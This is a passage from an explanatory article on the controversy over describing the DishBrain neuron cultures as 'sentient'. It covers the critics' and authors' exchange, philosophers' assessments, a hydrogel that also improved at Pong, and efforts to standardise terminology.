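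The authors write that they "at no point" implied that cultures could completely replace animal research. The record supports them. The press release raises only "the possibility of creating an alternative to animal testing" for new drugs and gene therapies, and the November review says that such systems may reduce animal testing "in certain cases".

The word "completely" makes this charge easy to deny, because people can expect too much of a technology without expecting it to replace everything. A flat layer of neurons might show how a drug changes firing or play, but it has no body, so it can't show what the drug does to appetite or sleep. The mouse cultures also depended on animals, since the team had to kill pregnant mice to get the embryonic cells, though the human cells avoid that problem.

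### Where the two sides agreed

Kagan and colleagues suggest that one might call the critics' letter "polemic", but they accept several of its concerns. They agree that how to define intelligent behaviour and sentience is an important question, that scientists should communicate accurately, and that ethical debates should not rest on misunderstandings.

In the short term, they propose that papers include glossaries and that journals allow room for them. Some of the DishBrain authors had already helped with a forthcoming paper on "organoid intelligence" that included one. In the longer term, they want researchers to agree on standard definitions, and they invite others to help.

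A glossary would have told readers of the DishBrain paper what "adaptive" and "intelligent" meant. It would have helped less with "sentience", which the paper already defined, and it would not have helped people who saw only the title or a headline. The second proposal deals with more of the problem. Kagan and colleagues give a good reason for it in the November review, where they concede that even when one paper defines a term, people can still disagree about its meaning if the rest of the field uses it differently. They cite the reply in *Neuron* at that point.

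## After the letters: attempts to agree on terms, and how the word is used now (2023–2026)

Karen Rommelfanger, Khara Ramos and Arleen Salles, who study the ethics of brain research, responded to the exchange with a third letter, *Conceptual conundrums for neuroscience*. According to Josepine Fernow on The Ethics Blog, they warned that people who already use a word in other ways may not understand it in its technical sense, and that scientists who assume otherwise risk trivialising the social and ethical effects of their vocabulary. They also asked whether scientists can responsibly treat their peers as the only audience that matters.

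This bears on the DishBrain authors' defence that readers should judge scientific language in the context of its field. Unlike the charge of overselling, it doesn't depend on anyone's motives, since even a careful author can't control how a word is used outside the journal. The press coverage mostly supports the point. AFP's story repeated the definition, but the authors could not make every reporter do so.

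Pär Segerdahl, who edits The Ethics Blog, thinks that a technical concept of sentience can stop being about sentience. He cites the linguist Noam Chomsky's remark that every serious study of language replaces common-sense usage with "some technical concept", and asks what makes the new concept a concept of *language*. He argues that the ordinary notion has to constrain the technical one if it is still to be about what people ordinarily call language. Otherwise, researchers are studying something they have defined themselves. He suggests that the same is true of sentience.

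His argument leaves room for technical definitions. Thermometer readings match what we feel often enough to connect temperature in physics with the feeling of warmth, though the two are different. The DishBrain definition is also connected to ordinary language, because Friston and his co-authors took it from the dictionary. Segerdahl exaggerates when he says only a specialist could understand what the team meant, since "responsive to sensory impressions" is plain English. But people who ask whether a culture is sentient rarely want to know whether it responds to electricity.

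### What philosophers and ethicists made of the claim

In *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), the philosopher Jonathan Birch accepts that DishBrain learned, and even that it is sentient by its makers' definition. But he considers that definition so minimal that it "trivializes the idea of sentience". All living cells would probably qualify, including those of a brain-dead person. The law lets doctors take organs from brain-dead patients because such patients are widely agreed to be unable to experience anything. A definition that counts their cells as sentient therefore doesn't help in deciding how to treat anyone.

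Birch led the team that reviewed more than three hundred studies for the British government and recommended protecting octopuses, crabs and their relatives under the Sentience Act. He defines a sentient being as one that can have experiences that feel good or bad, and he advises against the DishBrain paper's usage because it departs so far from how people use "sentient" in animal law and bioethics.

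He also proposes a way to decide when lab-grown brain tissue deserves precautions. Birch calls a system a "sentience candidate" if there is a realistic possibility that it is sentient and enough evidence to work out what precautions would help. Even a small system can qualify. Birch counts bees as candidates, and a bee has about a million neurons, roughly as many as a DishBrain culture. For neural organoids he suggests a "brainstem rule", under which an organoid becomes a candidate if it develops or connects to a working brainstem, or an artificial equivalent, that regulates arousal and produces sleep-wake cycles. Scientists disagree about which parts of the brain produce experience, but they largely agree that a human brain can't sustain it without a working midbrain, the top part of the brainstem.

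DishBrain doesn't meet this rule. Its cultures came from cortical cells, and the computer running the game doesn't regulate their arousal. But failing the rule doesn't prove that a system lacks sentience, because Birch offers it as a sufficient condition, not a necessary one.

Birch points out that behavioural tests rarely apply to organoids, which usually have no senses and no means of acting. DishBrain has electronic substitutes for both. One test his team uses for animals is whether they learn new ways to avoid a noxious stimulus. A DishBrain culture appears to do something similar when it learns to hit the ball and so receives fewer random bursts. Birch doesn't apply the test to DishBrain, and there is good reason for caution, because the test presupposes that the stimulus is noxious, and nobody knows whether anything is noxious to a layer of cortical cells. His team also doesn't treat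 any single test as proof.

Milford, Shaw and Starke (2023), in *Playing Brains*, are more worried about where such systems may lead. They argue from the theory the DishBrain authors themselves use:

1. According to the free energy principle, a culture behaves as if it were minimising surprise, and the experiment delivered unpredictable bursts after each miss.
2. The neuropsychologist Mark Solms, who has written about consciousness with Friston, holds that rising uncertainty feels unpleasant and falling uncertainty feels pleasant.
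3. If a culture were complex enough to feel anything, a miss would therefore feel bad.
4. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger holds that a system suffers only if it is conscious, has a model of itself, has preferences that events can thwart, and cannot distance itself from the bad state that results. A system like DishBrain might come to meet all four conditions.

Milford and colleagues question whether the existing cultures are conscious, since a human brain has about a hundred thousand times as many neurons, and they don't claim that the cultures suffer. They also doubt that a measurement could settle the matter. One test for consciousness in unresponsive patients stimulates the cortex with a magnetic pulse and measures the complexity of the electrical response. A culture is probably too small to score highly, and nobody would know how to interpret its score. Until there is some consensus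 about consciousness, they want strict limits on the number and types of neurons, on what experimenters do with them, and on how long experiments last. They think a moratorium on all related research may go too far.

The second step is the weak point. Milford and colleagues write as if the free energy principle implied that prediction errors feel bad, but that claim comes from Solms's theory. Friston has worked with Solms, but he is only one of ten DishBrain authors, and his 2020 essay says the formalism leaves the question of minds open. The case for a self-model is weaker still, since it rests mainly on the cultures' ability to adapt. The argument gives a reason to watch larger systems closely, but the DishBrain authors could reject its conclusion without contradicting their own theory.

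Kagan and three co-authors had replied to a similar worry in a 2022 commentary in an ethics journal. Milford and colleagues report that the commentary distinguished consciousness from the mere ability to respond to stimuli, and argued against applying a precautionary principle to brain organoids. Kagan had therefore published the missing disclaimer, but not where most readers of the *Neuron* title would see it. Cortical Labs had been less restrained in a 2021 post on Medium, which described the company's creation as "lit with the promethean fire of the human mind".

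Rouleau and Levin (2023), in *The Multiple Realizability of Sentience in Living Systems and Beyond*, side with the DishBrain paper, but they use "sentience" in the sense that paper had disclaimed. They define it as the capacity for subjective experience and argue that many kinds of system might have it, perhaps including single cells. A function is "multiply realizable" if different mechanisms can carry it out, as both silicon chips and living cells can compute. They think the same may be true of mental functions. They complain that scientists apply a double standard, calling it learning when an animal changes its behaviour because of past input, but often calling it adaptation when a slime mould does the same. They cite the thirty critics' letter as an example of "gatekeeping".

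This is a fair point about learning, since anyone can measure whether a culture's rallies get longer. It is much harder to extend to sentience. Rouleau and Levin concede that nobody can measure experience directly and that a system may act without experiencing anything. They also describe the DishBrain terms as consistent with "consensus definitions" of animal cognition and behaviour, but sentience had no consensus definition, and their own definition differs from the one they are defending.

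In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth avoids the word "sentience". He distinguishes "consciousness", meaning that it feels like something to be a system, from "intelligence", meaning what a system can do. In these terms, the Pong results concern intelligence and don't help settle whether the neurons are conscious.

### A gel that improved at Pong

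Birch tested the responsive definition by imagining what else would meet it, and a later experiment provided a real example. Strong, Holderbaum and Hayashi (2024), in *Electro-active polymer hydrogels exhibit emergent memory*, connected a gel with no living cells to a simulated game of Pong, in a set-up modelled on DishBrain.

The gel is polyacrylamide, which they had left in a weak salt solution. When electrodes stimulate part of it, ions (charged particles) gather there quickly, but they take much longer to spread out again. Each stimulation therefore leaves a trace that affects the response to the next one. Strong and colleagues describe the flow of ions, *J*, like this:

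$$J = \frac{D}{RT}\,\frac{du}{dx}, \qquad du = u_e + u_c + u_p$$

*D* measures how easily the ions diffuse, *R* is the gas constant, *T* is the temperature and *x* is distance. $u_e$ represents the pull of the electrodes. The other two terms represent the opposition that builds up as ions crowd together, with $u_c$ due to their concentration and $u_p$ due to their charge. Ions keep gathering until the pull and the opposition balance.

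The team represented the state of the game by stimulating the gel. The gel conducts better where there are more ions, so the team could read the ion concentrations from the electric current and use them to move the paddle. The gel's play improved over time, and Cosmos' *Jelly plays Pong and gets better at with practice* puts the improvement in hitting the ball at 10%.

Strong and colleagues claim in their title that the gel has "memory", a more modest word than "sentience". But the DishBrain definition seems to cover the gel too, because the gel responds to stimulation and its internal state changes in a way that improves its play. A defender of the definition could reply that the gel doesn't infer anything, but nobody measured inference directly in the cultures either.

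The free energy principle doesn't clearly separate the two cases. Strong and colleagues say that the ions move in a way that reduces free energy, and they compare this with Friston's theory. But the free energy in their equation is physical energy, while Friston's is a quantity calculated from probabilities. A ball rolling downhill also loses potential energy, without needing a model of the hill. The gel's behaviour is therefore not evidence that it performs active inference.

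None of this shows that the neurons failed to learn. The gel works by a different mechanism, and its 10% improvement was measured on different equipment, so it is hard to compare with a culture's. But the result shows that a system can get better at Pong without neurons, which makes improvement weak evidence of sentience in any richer sense. Rouleau and Levin might draw the opposite lesson, since they already object that scientists treat memory-like effects in materials as unrelated to learning in animals.

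### The attempt to agree on definitions

The DishBrain team's 2023 reply proposed glossaries for the short term and standard definitions for the longer term. Kagan, Razi and Anjali Bhat, who had all signed that reply, took up the longer-term plan with fourteen other researchers. *Towards a nomenclature consensus for diverse intelligent systems* (Kagan, Mahlis and colleagues) invited scientists, philosophers, bioethicists and others to help write a shared guide to terms for both biological systems and artificial intelligence. The final version appeared in *The Innovation* on 9 September 2024.

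By then, they had lost confidence in glossaries. They write that defining every ambiguous term in every paper is increasingly impractical, and that a glossary in each would put "an onerous burden on the readers, especially non-experts". Readers might have to learn a different meaning of the same word for each paper.

They propose that when a word can be used in both an empirical and a nominally qualitative way, authors should specify which they intend. An *empirical* usage refers to something measurable, and their example is "learning", which researchers can measure through changes in behaviour. A *nominally qualitative* usage refers to a subjective perspective, and their example is "phenomenal consciousness", for which they say there is no robust measure.

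If Kagan and colleagues had marked "sentience" as an empirical term in 2022, careful readers would have known at once that the paper made no claim about experience. They still would not have known what the measure was, because the paper's definition leaves that unclear. Marking a term as empirical helps only if the author also says which result would show that the term doesn't apply. Under the 2024 call, definitions should also be "theory-agnostic", meaning that people can accept them whatever theory they favour. The account of sentience behind the DishBrain paper probably would not qualify, because it depends on the free energy principle's idea of a sensory state.

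To reach agreement, Kagan and colleagues chose a modified Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously and reconsider their answers over several rounds:

1. Large language models compare existing definitions in the literature to provide a starting point.
2. All collaborators receive an online questionnaire with fairly open questions about a list of terms chosen in advance.
3. The organisers group overlapping answers into categories.
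4. Collaborators see a summary of the group's answers and respond again. The organisers repeat the grouping and consultation until agreement reaches "a suitable level".
5. If a term still has no agreed definition, a weighted majority vote decides.

Anonymity helps because it lets a junior researcher disagree with a famous one without a public argument. The benefit of using language models is less clear. Kagan and colleagues say it gives a starting point "unbiased by any single human perspective", but a model trained on the literature may still favour its most common usage.

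The vote matters most for a word like "sentience", on which people are unlikely to agree. Kagan and colleagues don't say how they would weight the votes, and the weights could decide the result. Suppose that 60 of 100 participants prefer the experiential definition and 40 the responsive one. If the votes of those 40 counted double because of their expertise, the responsive definition would win by 80 to 60, and the other 60 participants would have little reason to adopt it. Kagan and colleagues acknowledge that people will probably still disagree about some terms after a vote, but they hope the guide will be more useful than current usage.

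The call criticises earlier guidelines because selected experts wrote them with little input from the wider community, and it invites anyone interested to take part. But participants had to register on the website of Cortical Labs, which employs Kagan and Michael Mahlis and has a commercial interest in how people describe its products. As of December 2026, the project does not appear to have published survey results or a finished guide.

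### The authors' wording since

Two papers from 2025 by members of the DishBrain team describe this research without the disputed word. *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures* (Khajehnejad, Habibollahi et al., 2025), co-written by Kagan and Razi, describes DishBrain as a system that displays "simple biological intelligence" and does not use "sentience" in its abstract or introduction. It also attributes "semantic confusion" in comparisons between biological and machine learning to conflicting terms.

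Their results show why even "intelligence" must be used carefully. Like the team's 2024 study, the paper compares cultures with three standard learning algorithms. After training for tens of thousands of rallies, all three algorithms overtook the cultures. The result supports a claim about how quickly neurons learn from little experience, but not that they play better than the algorithms in general.

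Kagan, Habibollahi and colleagues (2025) review the wider field in *Harnessing Intelligence from Brain Cells In Vitro*, this time without Razi as a co-author. They write in the abstract that the core function of neural tissue is to "process information and respond accordingly". This wording is close to what Kagan had told the BBC he meant by "sentient", and it needs no special definition.

The absence of "sentient" from the abstracts does not mean the word has been withdrawn, and both papers keep "intelligence", to which the critics had also objected. The review also sets a new goal, a "minimal viable brain", by which Kagan and colleagues mean the smallest set of neural cell types that can produce a given kind of information processing. That name could cause a similar dispute. Birch predicted that playful labels exaggerating the similarity to human brains would give way to cautious ones as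 ethical concern grew, but in 2025 the team was still calling its system DishBrain.
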